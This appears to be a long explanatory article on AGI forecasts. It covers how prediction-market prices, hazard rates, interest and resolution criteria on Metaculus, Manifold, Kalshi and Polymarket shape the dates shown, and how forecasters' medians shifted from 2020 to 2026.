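Hazard rates are a good test of whether a curve makes sense, and this curve does badly. It would be strange to believe that AGI had a one-in-three chance of arriving in 2028 and no chance in 2032. Prices from four days earlier, listed on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2036?*, suggest that much of the pattern is noise. On 9 April the hazard rate was 27% instead of 11% for 2029, and 3% instead of 13% for 2030. Over those four days the price for "before 2029" rose by four points while the price for "before 2030" fell by four. News about AI is unlikely to explain this, because anything that makes AGI more likely before 2029 should normally make it more likely before 2030 too. From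 2034 onwards, every price moved by less than a point, probably because hardly anyone was trading.

The median is steadier than the hazard rates, but it still moved from 21 November to 1 October 2028 over the same four days. If the 2029 market alone had then dropped from 56% to 51%, the median would have moved to mid-December.

The size of such a shift, in years, is roughly the change in probability divided by the number of points the curve gains per year around the median. The April 2025 curve gained 24 points in 2028, so a five-point change corresponded to a shift of about two and a half months. The October 2026 Metaculus forecast for general AI gained around nine points a year just before its median, so the same change there would correspond to roughly half a year.

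Gaps between the dates add more uncertainty. In October 2025, Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* gave a 42% chance of release before 2030 and 60% before 2032, with no market in between. A straight line between those two points puts the median in late November 2030. Only 11 people had traded, and if one of them had raised the 2030 price by five points, the median would have moved to June 2030.

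The shifts are largest when the prices stop short of 50% and someone has to extend the curve. In April and May 2026, Manifold's yearly markets stood at 3% for AGI before 2027, 15% before 2028 and 29% before 2029. The hazard rate for 2028 was therefore 14 ÷ 85, or about 16%. If it stayed the same in every later year, the median would fall in December 2030. Now move the 2029 market by five points and repeat the calculation:

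| AGI before 2029 | Hazard rate for 2028 | Median if that rate continues |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 11% | September 2032 |
| 29% | 16% | December 2030 |
| 34% | 22% | February 2030 |

A single market with about 1,000 mana in its pool can move the date by more than two and a half years in total. Its price affects the date in two ways, by setting both the starting point and the rate at which the curve continues.

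The date also depends on which summary of the curve the countdown displays. Applying the Big Clock's averaging formula to the full set of prices from 13 April 2025, with everything after 2047 counted as 2049, gives 2032. The median date implied by the same prices is October 2028.

### The AGI Timelines Dashboard

The AGI Timelines Dashboard, from Goodheart Labs, combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into one headline year, which was 2031 in early 2026. Pooling reduces error when several people estimate the same quantity, because their mistakes partly cancel. But the questions on these sites are about different events, so the combined year reflects differences in wording as well as disagreement about AI.

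Two common ways to pool forecasts are to average their dates or to combine their probabilities. Atkinson used the second, more careful method when updating Epoch AI's review of published timelines, fitting a smooth curve to each forecast and then combining the probabilities for each year using the geometric mean of their odds. This uses the whole of each forecast and avoids treating a median and an average year as the same kind of number.

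Either way, the combined median must fall between the earliest and latest medians used. In October 2026, the Metaculus dates were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. Their average is early April 2029, but forecasters didn't expect either system then, and no set of conditions defines the event that this date is supposed to predict.

The choice of questions can easily affect the date more than any change of opinion. Adding the Big Clock's May 2026 reading of 2046 to those two dates would push the average to around the end of 2034. Removing a question can also shift the date, even in the wrong direction. If a dashboard averaged these two dates and dropped settled questions, its date would jump from April 2029 to November 2030 once Metaculus declared that weakly general AI had arrived, making AGI seem 19 months further away just as a milestone was reached.

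The headline is still a convenient summary of the general mood on these sites, but anyone who wants to act on it is better off using the separate forecast for the event that matters to them.

### Why a wrong price can last for years

The calculations so far are based on treating a price as a probability. That works for a bet that settles next week, but less well for a four-year contract, because the money in it could have been earning interest elsewhere.

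At 4% interest, a dollar paid in four years is worth 1 ÷ 1.04⁴ today, or 85.5 cents. If the true chance of AGI before the deadline is 10%, a Yes share is worth 0.10 × 85.5, or about 8.5 cents, and is worth buying only below that price. A No share is worth 0.90 × 85.5, or about 77 cents. No costs a dollar minus the price of Yes, so it is worth buying only when Yes costs more than 23 cents. Nobody gains by correcting a Yes price that implies a chance between about 8.5% and 23%.

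The width of this band depends only on the interest rate and the wait. For the same true chance of 10% and the same 4% interest, it grows as follows:

| Years until payment | Prices that nobody gains by correcting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% to 13.5% |
| 4 | 8.5% to 23% |
| 10 | 6.8% to 39% |

For an unlikely event, most of the band lies above the true probability. Long shots can therefore stay overpriced for years, which makes a countdown based on their prices show too early a date. Payment timing adds to the overpricing, because Yes holders usually collect soon after AGI arrives, while No holders must wait for the deadline.

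Traders on Manifold can buy mana with money but can't withdraw it, as the research group AI Impacts explains, so they can't move it into a savings account. They can instead bet on something that settles sooner. If a skilled trader can make 20% a year that way, a four-year market on an event with a true chance of 10% could be priced anywhere from 5% to 57% without being worth that trader's bet. One trader on the 2027 market thought the price was wrong but left it alone, writing that, with more mana and the patience to wait for resolution, the only reasonable bet would be to put everything on No.

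Interest on open positions narrows the band, because the trader gives up less by waiting. Kalshi began paying it in 2024, at a variable rate that started around 4%. Polymarket followed in 2025 with a 4% annual reward, but only for shares in selected long-dated markets, so a given AGI contract may not qualify. If the exchange pays 3.5% and the trader could get 4% elsewhere, the band around 10% shrinks from 8.5–23% to about 10–12%.

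Manifold has used loans for the same purpose. It lends traders back part of their stake while a market is still open, so they can use that mana again, and deducts the loan from the final payout. Loans would remove the whole cost of waiting only if they returned the full stake on the first day; slower loans remove part of it.

Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices widen the band further. Kalshi's standard fee per contract has been 7% of the price multiplied by one minus the price, or about 1.7 cents on the 2030 contract in the table above. Including the fee, Yes would have cost 49.7 cents and No 58.7 cents. With four years to wait and no interest on the position, neither purchase would have been profitable if the true chance was between 31% and 58%. With 3.5% interest, the range would have been 40% to 51%. Even this narrower range extends just past 50%, so the price does not settle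 whether an announcement before 2030 was more likely than not.

### When the payout may be worthless

Betting on AGI raises a problem that betting on an election does not, because AGI could change what money is worth. The Manifold trader who favoured No gave this as a reason, saying that if AGI arrived, everyone would be finished and there would be no point in having mana. Another trader replied that people would still be alive and well for quite some time afterwards.

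Suppose traders give AGI a 40% chance of arriving before a deadline, but think a dollar will be only half as useful to them if it does. A Yes share bought at price *P* gains 1 − *P* if AGI arrives in time and loses *P* if it doesn't. Traders break even when 0.4 × 0.5 × (1 − *P*) equals 0.6 × *P*, which gives a price of 25%. The market could therefore trade at 25% even if every trader believes the chance is 40% and none is making a mistake.

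The bias can also run the other way. Someone who expects to lose their job to AGI might need the money more if AGI arrives, and would be willing to overpay for Yes as insurance. If a dollar were twice as useful after AGI, the same calculation would give a price of 57%. Bond yields also depend on how much people expect to need money later, so economists who look for AGI expectations in them face a related question.

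Traders also risk never being paid. An exchange has to survive, keep its customers' money safe and agree that the event has happened, perhaps during an economic upheaval. The risk is greatest for markets on systems powerful enough to transform the economy, because the exchange or the money might not last long enough for traders who were right to be paid. A contract on an announcement by OpenAI carries the least risk, since it could pay within days while life went on much as before.

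## What has to happen for the question to be settled

Traders get paid and forecasters get a score only after someone decides whether the event has happened, using written rules called resolution criteria. These rules often describe something much narrower than the question's title, so they are worth reading before the forecast.

### Metaculus' question on weakly general AI

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is the original version of the site's question on weakly general AI. It asks for a single software system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

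1. Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that could pass for human in a text conversation.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and the system has to work out what "it" is.
3. Match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that took a score of 600. The system must work from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
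4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The system also has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in the game, so four specialised programs packaged together would not count.

A public demonstration can settle the question, and so can a confident, credible statement by developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. The official date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, which may be well before the vote.

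According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The question requires a single model to meet all four criteria, but the models of late 2026 are better than the three he named, so his use of several models matters little now.

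The Turing test is the easiest condition to accept as met. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, which a trader linked to on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, people chatted with a human and with GPT-4.5 and had to say which was the human. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time. The chats lasted five minutes, so someone judging the question strictly could still ask for longer ones.

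Mollick gave GPT-3 too much credit on the Winograd schemas, because OpenAI's paper reported that it scored only 78% on Winogrande. But Google reported 91% for its PaLM 2 model in 2023, so AI has met this criterion too.

Models that have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad can get the required SAT score, but the limit on training data might be an obstacle. AI companies train their models on much of the web, which must contain more than ten SAT papers, and they don't publish a list of their training data. Read literally, the rule could exclude every leading model. A sensible judge would probably ignore it, but forecasters have to guess whether the judge will do so.

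The remaining condition is *Montezuma's Revenge*. Specialised programs such as Uber's Go-Explore had beaten the game by 2019, but only after far more than 100 hours of simulated play. The nearest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard rules, which delete that reasoning after every move. When it could keep its reasoning, it needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

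A system that can learn the ARC-AGI-3 games may well be able to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. But those games wait for the player to move, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps, which a model that thinks for several seconds would miss. The criteria don't say whether a tester may pause the game while the model thinks.

### When only one criterion is left

A question with four conditions resolves when the last one is met. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met by some date, the chance of all four being met by then would be only 41%. Once three are met, the probability for the whole question is the probability of the fourth, and news about the other three should have no effect. For example, a model that could prove any theorem in mathematics would not bring the resolution date closer unless it could also get through 24 rooms of an Atari game.

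Even if an AI system can play the game, the question can't be settled until someone has it play and publishes the result, or its developer vouches for it. AI companies have little to gain from either, because beating a game from 1984 would impress few customers.

Suppose Metaculus forecasters were certain that a suitable system already existed and that someone was equally likely to run the test in any given month until it was done. Their median of 3 September 2027, about ten months away when they gave it, would then imply a chance of roughly 7% a month. But forecasters who expected the first capable system to arrive the following summer could give the same median. The date alone therefore doesn't show whether they are predicting AI progress or how long it will take a hobbyist to run the test. If a suitable system does already exist, one person with an emulator and a free week could settle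 the "weakly general AI" question most of a year before the median date.

The rules don't require anyone to settle the question soon. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has a closing date of 1 January 2200. The last 1% of Thompson's countdown has a similar weakness, since it depends on a robot assembling flat-pack furniture.

### Metaculus' question on general AI

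The stricter question, whose median was 8 November 2030 in October 2026, also has four conditions and also requires a single system that can explain what it is doing. Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* summarises them:

| Condition | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Pass a long, adversarial Turing test against well-informed judges | Not on public evidence |
| Assemble a model car from the instructions that a human would get | Not on public evidence |
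| Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and 90% on average | The average yes, the minimum uncertain |
| Solve at least 90% of problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, on the first try | Probably |

The Turing test here is much harder than the one GPT-4.5 passed. The Manifold page compares it to a version in which each interview lasts at least two hours, the judges have PhD-level expertise in AI and the human contestants have PhD-level expertise in a scientific or technical field. GPT-4.5 passed in five-minute chats with ordinary participants, which is little evidence of how a model would do in the harder test. Someone also has to recruit the experts, so this condition, like the Atari game, could delay the date.

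Gemini Ultra reached the required average on MMLU in 2023. The minimum of 75% in every subject is harder to reach because some answers in the test's answer key are wrong. When Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of the test in 2024, they found errors in 57% of the virology questions. A system that knew virology perfectly could score below 75% because some of its correct answers wouldn't match the key. AI companies rarely publish APPS scores now that they have harder coding tests, but it would be surprising if their best models fell short of the requirement.

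Current AI systems fall short most clearly on the model car. Gemini Robotics 2 still failed most of the time at screwing in light bulbs, and the car has many parts that are smaller and more fiddly than a bulb.

The two Metaculus medians are more than three years apart. Judging by the questions' criteria, much of that gap is probably the time forecasters expect robots to need to develop manual dexterity, rather than the time between a weak general intelligence and a strong one. If robots are the last obstacle, the November 2030 date is likely too late as an estimate of when AI will be able to do office work.

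### The markets whose author disappeared

Manifold's yearly markets began with a much looser rule. Their creator, a user called RemNi, wrote that each would resolve to Yes if someone built AGI and publicly announced it before the year in its title. The description defined AGI as the ability to do any intellectual task a human can, including learning quickly and from experience. When a trader asked how this would work in practice, RemNi planned to stay close to the general consensus and to write a list of criteria if no good one turned up, according to a comment on Manifold.

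RemNi then deleted the account without leaving a list. In March 2025 a moderator who posts as dreev asked the traders what to do, and suggested copying the Turing-test rules of the market behind the Big Clock. Most of those who replied disliked the idea:

- Learning from experience, which some traders considered the best part of the original definition, would disappear.
- AI companies train their models not to deceive people, so a test of deception might be passed a year or two late.
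- Judges who know the weaknesses of language models would set traps that many humans would also fall into.
- An AI might be clever enough while nobody bothered to hold the test. Traders would then be betting on the testers.

Another option was to cancel the markets and return everyone's stake, but that would have taken back profits some traders had already made. A third was to define AGI as a "drop-in remote worker", an idea from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. An AI would qualify if it could do everything a remote employee does on a computer.

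In a summary on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, the moderator, dreev, disclosed heavy bets on No in these markets. dreev also expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to meet than the Turing test, so choosing that definition would favor those bets. One trader asked for moderators without positions to decide instead.

Another moderator, Stralor, announced the decision on 2 November 2025. The yearly markets now follow dreev's existing market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* If that market resolves No for a given year and all earlier ones, the yearly market also resolves No. If it resolves Yes, the moderators still have to look into the details before they pay out. The yearly markets are therefore at least as strict as dreev's.

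Dreev's own definition was still unfinished in April 2025, when Manifold displayed a warning not to trade until people had settled the criteria, although 40 people already had traded. The working version required that anyone hiring a remote worker would prefer the AI for almost every kind of job, leaving aside legal, ethical and public-relations reasons. A system that was slower and more expensive than a person would not count, and a company's claim alone would not be enough. Dreev promised to be open about the reasoning and to hand over the final decision if necessary. One trader still sold their whole position because they thought nobody should bet on judgement calls.

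It is hard to tell how much the new rule moved prices. The market for 2026 had fallen to 1.1% the day before the decision, with two months left. The market for 2027 fell from 18% in May 2025 to 3% a year later, but most of that year had passed without AGI. The market for 2029 is more informative because its deadline was still far away. It fell from 52% in early April 2025 to 29% in April 2026. Based on the 2025 prices of the markets for earlier years, a year without AGI should have lowered it only to about 48%. The remaining fall of about 19 points had other causes, which may include the rule.

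Traders disagreed about why the odds had fallen. One blamed fading hype, since OpenAI's o3 had raised expectations at the start of 2025 and the models that followed had disappointed people. Another thought traders had realised the creator was gone and expected moderators to be more conservative. Bets from March 2025 give the second view some support. Around the time the argument over definitions began, one trader spent 4,000 mana to push the market for 2026 from 10% to 5%, and another spent 1,250 to push it down from 9%.

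Both explanations could be true. Either way, Manifold's prices from before and after November 2025 refer to two different events. In early April 2025, the yearly markets implied a median date of late November 2028. A year later, they implied about December 2030, and an unknown part of that delay came from the change in rules.

### What counts as an announcement

A contract on whether a company will announce AGI can be settled without defining the term. Kalshi's one-sentence rule for OpenAI, as Solflare reproduces it, requires only that the company announce it has attained AGI, and Kalshi checks this with OpenAI.

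The rule for an announcement by any company is more precise. The company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. According to Solflare, phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't qualify, and neither does anything said before the contract opened. But to count, a company only needs two outlets on a list of business news sources to have covered its finances or corporate profile. A start-up seeking publicity could meet that requirement and then settle the contract with a press release. This may partly explain why traders in June 2026 gave a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029 and 73% before 2031.

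The prices for OpenAI alone have been much lower, and for 2026 they stayed within the 11% to 15% that The Information reported. Kalshi's price was 15% in April 2026, and Polymarket's was 12% in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* If the price stays level as the deadline approaches, traders must think an announcement in any given month has become more likely. A price of 12% works out at about 1.1% a month with a full year left and about 1.8% a month with seven months left.

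Jensen Huang has twice declared that AGI has arrived, and neither declaration meets these rules. The first was on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026. Fridman described AGI as a system that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang answered that he thought "we've achieved AGI". Jacobs (2026) points out in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang added that Fridman had not said the company must last. Huang also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. It is unclear whether "we" meant Nvidia, the industry or humanity, but Kalshi requires an explicit statement about the company.

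In September Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He was congratulating OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra and promising 400,000 more Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He was giving his opinion of another company's product, so his post can't settle a contract on an announcement by OpenAI. He also didn't claim that Nvidia had developed AGI. The AI researcher Gary Marcus rightly complained in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, but announcement contracts don't require either.

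At the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI.

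Holders of Yes shares can reasonably argue that Brockman is OpenAI's president, that he was speaking at the company's own press briefing, and that Axios is on Kalshi's list of sources for the any-company contract. Holders of No shares can argue that he spoke only for himself and passed up an invitation to make the statement official. No seems a slightly better reading of "OpenAI announces". Four days later, Benzinga was still reporting on bets about what OpenAI would announce before 2027, so his remarks had not immediately ended the betting.

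Small differences in wording could have changed the result. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, which resolved No in August 2025, counted statements from key executives. A market on Astra with the same rule would probably have resolved Yes. Polymarket's 2025 contract on OpenAI also accepted an announcement by an official representative, and treated both OpenAI's own information and a consensus of credible reporting as evidence. ClearMarket notes that the rules for the 2026 contract name several sources without specifying which one prevails. Disputes on Polymarket go to UMA, where a proposed outcome stands unless someone challenges it. Holders of a digital token vote on challenges, and they would have to decide whether a president's personal opinion is a company announcement.

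The price also depends on OpenAI's contracts and publicity, which can change without any change in what its models can do. Until April 2026, reaching AGI would have ended the company's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. The two companies then agreed that the payments would run through 2030 regardless of technological progress, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). OpenAI can now talk about AGI more freely, but it has less reason to formally declare that it has been reached.

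### Rules that people can apply and rules that matter

The case for narrow criteria is that strangers can agree on whether a system has met them. The weakly general question uses established tests because its author found AGI hard to define, and he accepted that they might set a lower bar. Traders in Manifold's yearly markets, which lacked such criteria, spent months arguing about what they had bet on and ended up with a definition written by someone who was betting against most of them.

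Critics reply that a list of tests can miss what people want to know. AI systems met most of the conditions for weakly general AI without replacing many of the college graduates whose abilities the tests were supposed to capture. Dreev similarly points out that AI systems keep gaining abilities that once seemed to require AGI, from grandmaster chess to explaining jokes, without being AGI. One defender of RemNi's original wording thought its three sentences achieved more than the three pages of the Metaculus questions.

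The same worry applies to Metaculus's stricter question. In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76% chance on it being absurd to call the system that settles that question AGI, for example because the system can't acquire new abilities. Only seven people had traded, and the market is a very vague check on a narrow question, because its creator will decide the outcome mainly by how he or she feels about the system.

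Some forecasters may also not have read the criteria. If half of a crowd predicts when AI will pass the listed tests and the other half predicts whatever the title suggests to them, the median is not a forecast of either event.

Even so, narrow criteria are more useful because readers can see what they leave out. A reader can see that the general AI question requires building a model car and adjust for that, but has no way to adjust for what a moderator will think in 2029. The reader does have to substitute the criteria for the title every time, so that "AGI by November 2030" becomes "even odds by November 2030 that one system has built a model car and passed a long interrogation and two written tests".

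| Indicator | What settles it | Who judges | Main way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system meets four conditions, probably the Atari game last | The question's author and two experts, if people disagree | Nobody runs the last test |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a hard Turing test, builds a model car and reaches two test scores | Metaculus | Clumsy robots delay a date that people read as being about intelligence |
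| Manifold, yearly markets | An AI that employers prefer for almost all remote work, and possibly more | Moderators | Comparing prices from before and after the change of rules |
| Manifold, Big Clock | An AI passes a demanding Turing test | Manifold | Nobody holds the test, or the AI won't pretend to be human |
| Kalshi, any company | A company explicitly says it has achieved AGI | Kalshi, using company statements and news reports | A small firm says so for publicity |
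| Kalshi and Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Kalshi; UMA's voters for disputes on Polymarket | Mistaking a forecast of OpenAI's publicity for a forecast of its technology |

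## How the forecast dates have moved since 2020

Metaculus has the longest public record of AGI forecasts made under written rules. Its question on weakly general AI opened in January 2020, and the first 20 or so forecasters gave a median of 2050. By October 2026 about 1,800 people had answered, and the median was September 2027.

### The medians since 2020

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | Time left | General AI | Time left |
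|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years | About 2070 | 50 years |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | 20 years | Mid-2057 | 35 years |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 2¾ years | October 2031 | 8½ years |
| Early 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 2¾ years | 31 July 2032 | 7½ years |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2 years | June 2033 | 7½ years |
| February 2026 | – | – | 2033 | 7 years |
| Spring 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 2 years | – | – |
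| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months | 8 November 2030 | 4 years |

Most of the figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The article is undated, but it mentions Microsoft's study of GPT-4, so it dates from March 2023 or later. The 2070 figure is rougher and comes from a remark by Sarma and colleagues that Metaculus forecasts had moved from 50 years away to five. Five years was too short for general AI, which the crowd still put more than seven years away in October 2025.

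About two thirds of the total shift in the forecast date for general AI, and a larger share of the shift for weakly general AI, happened in the year to spring 2023. The Decoder reported that both dates moved by about 25 years in that year, which is right only for general AI. The date for weakly general AI moved closer by almost 17 years, and the other eight or so years of the shift came between 2020 and 2022.

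The countdown to the weaker milestone then barely shortened over three years. The median forecast date was two and three quarter years away in spring 2023 and still two years away in spring 2026, because it had moved 29 months later. January 2026, the date that had made the headlines, passed with the question still open, but this is only weak evidence against the crowd's 2023 forecast.

The trend reversed in 2026. That spring, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was June 2028, and by October it was more than nine months earlier. For general AI, the lower quartile moved less than seven months earlier between October 2025 and October 2026, from October 2028 to March 2028. The median moved two years and seven months earlier, and the upper quartile almost nine years, from June 2045 to October 2036. The crowd raised its probability of AGI in the next year or two only a little, while shifting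 a lot of probability from the 2040s to earlier dates.

Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will arrive. The median answer fell from 42 months in early 2025 to 33 that October and 28 a year later. Adding 28 months to the September 2027 forecast for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the crowd expects the first *general* AI. Medians can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered this question. But the most likely explanation for the mismatch is that a general AI has to assemble a model car, and a superintelligence might not have robotic hands.

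### Which events moved the crowd

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, both during the year when the forecast dates fell sharply. The Decoder wrote that language models were probably the reason. For weakly general AI, there is stronger evidence for this than timing, because language models were starting to meet the question's conditions, such as the SAT score. For general AI, the only evidence is timing. Neither release could build a model car, as that question requires, so forecasters had presumably changed their view of AI as a whole.

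ChatGPT probably gets too much credit for shortening AGI timelines. Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose record appears below, wrote in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. He cut ten years from his median forecast for AGI. The two readings of the crowd's forecast are a year apart, so they don't show how much of its drop had happened by then.

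The later releases are even harder to connect with the dates. OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, appeared between the readings of spring 2023 and early 2025, but both medians moved later over that period. Perhaps the medians had moved later still before o3 brought them partway back. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the median for general AI moved from July 2032 to June 2033 between the readings before and after its release. The median for weakly general AI moved by only four days over the same period, which makes disappointment with GPT-5 a doubtful explanation for the 11-month shift.

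The possible causes in 2026 are Gemini Robotics 2 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A better robot is a plausible reason for an earlier forecast on the general question, where dexterity is probably the last obstacle, but here too the only evidence is that the timing matches.

Metaculus lets users list and vote on the "key factors" behind a forecast, but the votes on Anthony's question seem to explain little about its forecast. In October 2025 the top two factors were a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, with 22. A factor about AI agents that could reliably carry out more than 50 steps had one vote, and someone had marked it as a reason for a *later* date.

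### Movement without news

A median forecast can move later simply because time passes without the event happening. In early 2025 the crowd on Anthony's question gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 25 December 2025. If every forecaster had ruled out the dates already past on that day and changed nothing else, the new median would have been the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance, which is the 25% ruled out plus half of the remaining 75%. A straight line between the old median and the old upper quartile of March 2032 puts that date in January 2030, and a more realistic curve would put it somewhat earlier.

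The actual median in spring 2026 was June 2028, so it had moved later by less than the passage of time alone should have caused. Either the news of 2025 on balance gave forecasters reason to expect earlier dates, or many of them never removed the dates that had already passed from their forecasts.

The combined forecast of early 2025 still had 0.2% of its probability on dates before 27 March 2020, so some forecasters had certainly either not updated their curves or drawn them carelessly. Old forecasts like these keep the median early as the years go by, although the site limits their effect by giving recent forecasts more weight.

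That preference gives newcomers a large influence on the median. The crowd grew from about 20 people in 2020 to 747 in spring 2023 and 1,523 in early 2025, so the 2050 forecast came from a small group of enthusiasts and the 2026 forecast from a crowd nearly 40 times as large. Around 100 more people joined between October 2025 and October 2026. If theirs had been the newest 100 forecasts out of 1,800, they would have carried about 70% of the weight, and the median could have moved by years without any earlier forecaster changing their mind. Metaculus doesn't publish how much of the movement comes from newcomers and how much from people revising old forecasts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

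Metaculus also changed the question's title, which first asked about the first "Artificial General Intelligence system" and later about a "weakly general" one. The conditions were always fairly modest, but someone who answered from the title in 2020 had good reason to choose a later date than someone who does so today.

### Two forecasters who give their reasons

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland both work at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. That scenario describes AI taking over its own development within a few years. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher cognitive standard than in either Metaculus question, but it doesn't require a robot. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their medians up to January 2026. The April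 2026 figures below apply a subsequent shift of about a year and a half.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland thought people in AI safety were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on two tests |
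| December 2022 | 2027 | – | None, though Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4; Lifland does not remember exactly |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Partly, Lifland was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Early results from the project's model, and high scores on a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo accepted an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work; Lifland's model gave early dates |
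| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland corrected the model, and an experiment found that AI tools slowed programmers down; Kokotajlo had talked to another researcher |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo saw progress falling behind *AI 2027*; Lifland had first results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland adjusted the finished model's dates by judgement |
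| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | METR's measurements were rising faster than expected |

Kokotajlo's earliest median dates are approximate because the project inferred them from the chance he gave of human-level AI by 2040, which was 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020. His November 2020 figure of 2030 was for a "point of no return", which may not coincide with AGI. Even so, he had moved to around 2030 well over a year before the Metaculus crowd did. GPT-3 appeared between his two 2020 forecasts, but he recorded no reason for the change.

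Surprisingly, hardly any of the reasons for the 2025 slide concern a disappointing new AI model. Lifland's forecast moved four years later between April and November, mostly because he and his colleagues had found errors in one model of AI progress and then built another. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

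Others attributed the later dates to AI's remaining limitations. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by the Romanian channel Antena 3 in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, said that many people had pushed their dates back as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. He also thought they had underestimated the inertia of the real world. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the revisions as an admission that AGI was not coming in 2027 and probably not this decade. However, Kokotajlo's median was then around 2030, which implied about a 50% chance of AGI this decade.

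Much of the press overstated how far the forecasts had moved. The "2027" in *AI 2027* was the year its writers thought most likely, but their medians were already later. News stories compared that year with dates from the new model, and several presented dates based on Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

### METR's time horizons

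METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides a way to compare these changes in forecasts with changes in what AI can do. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes 50% of the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

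Forecasters moved their dates later in 2025 even though AI abilities, by this measure, were growing as fast as before. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, that the models released around the turn of the year continued a fast trend that had begun in 2024.

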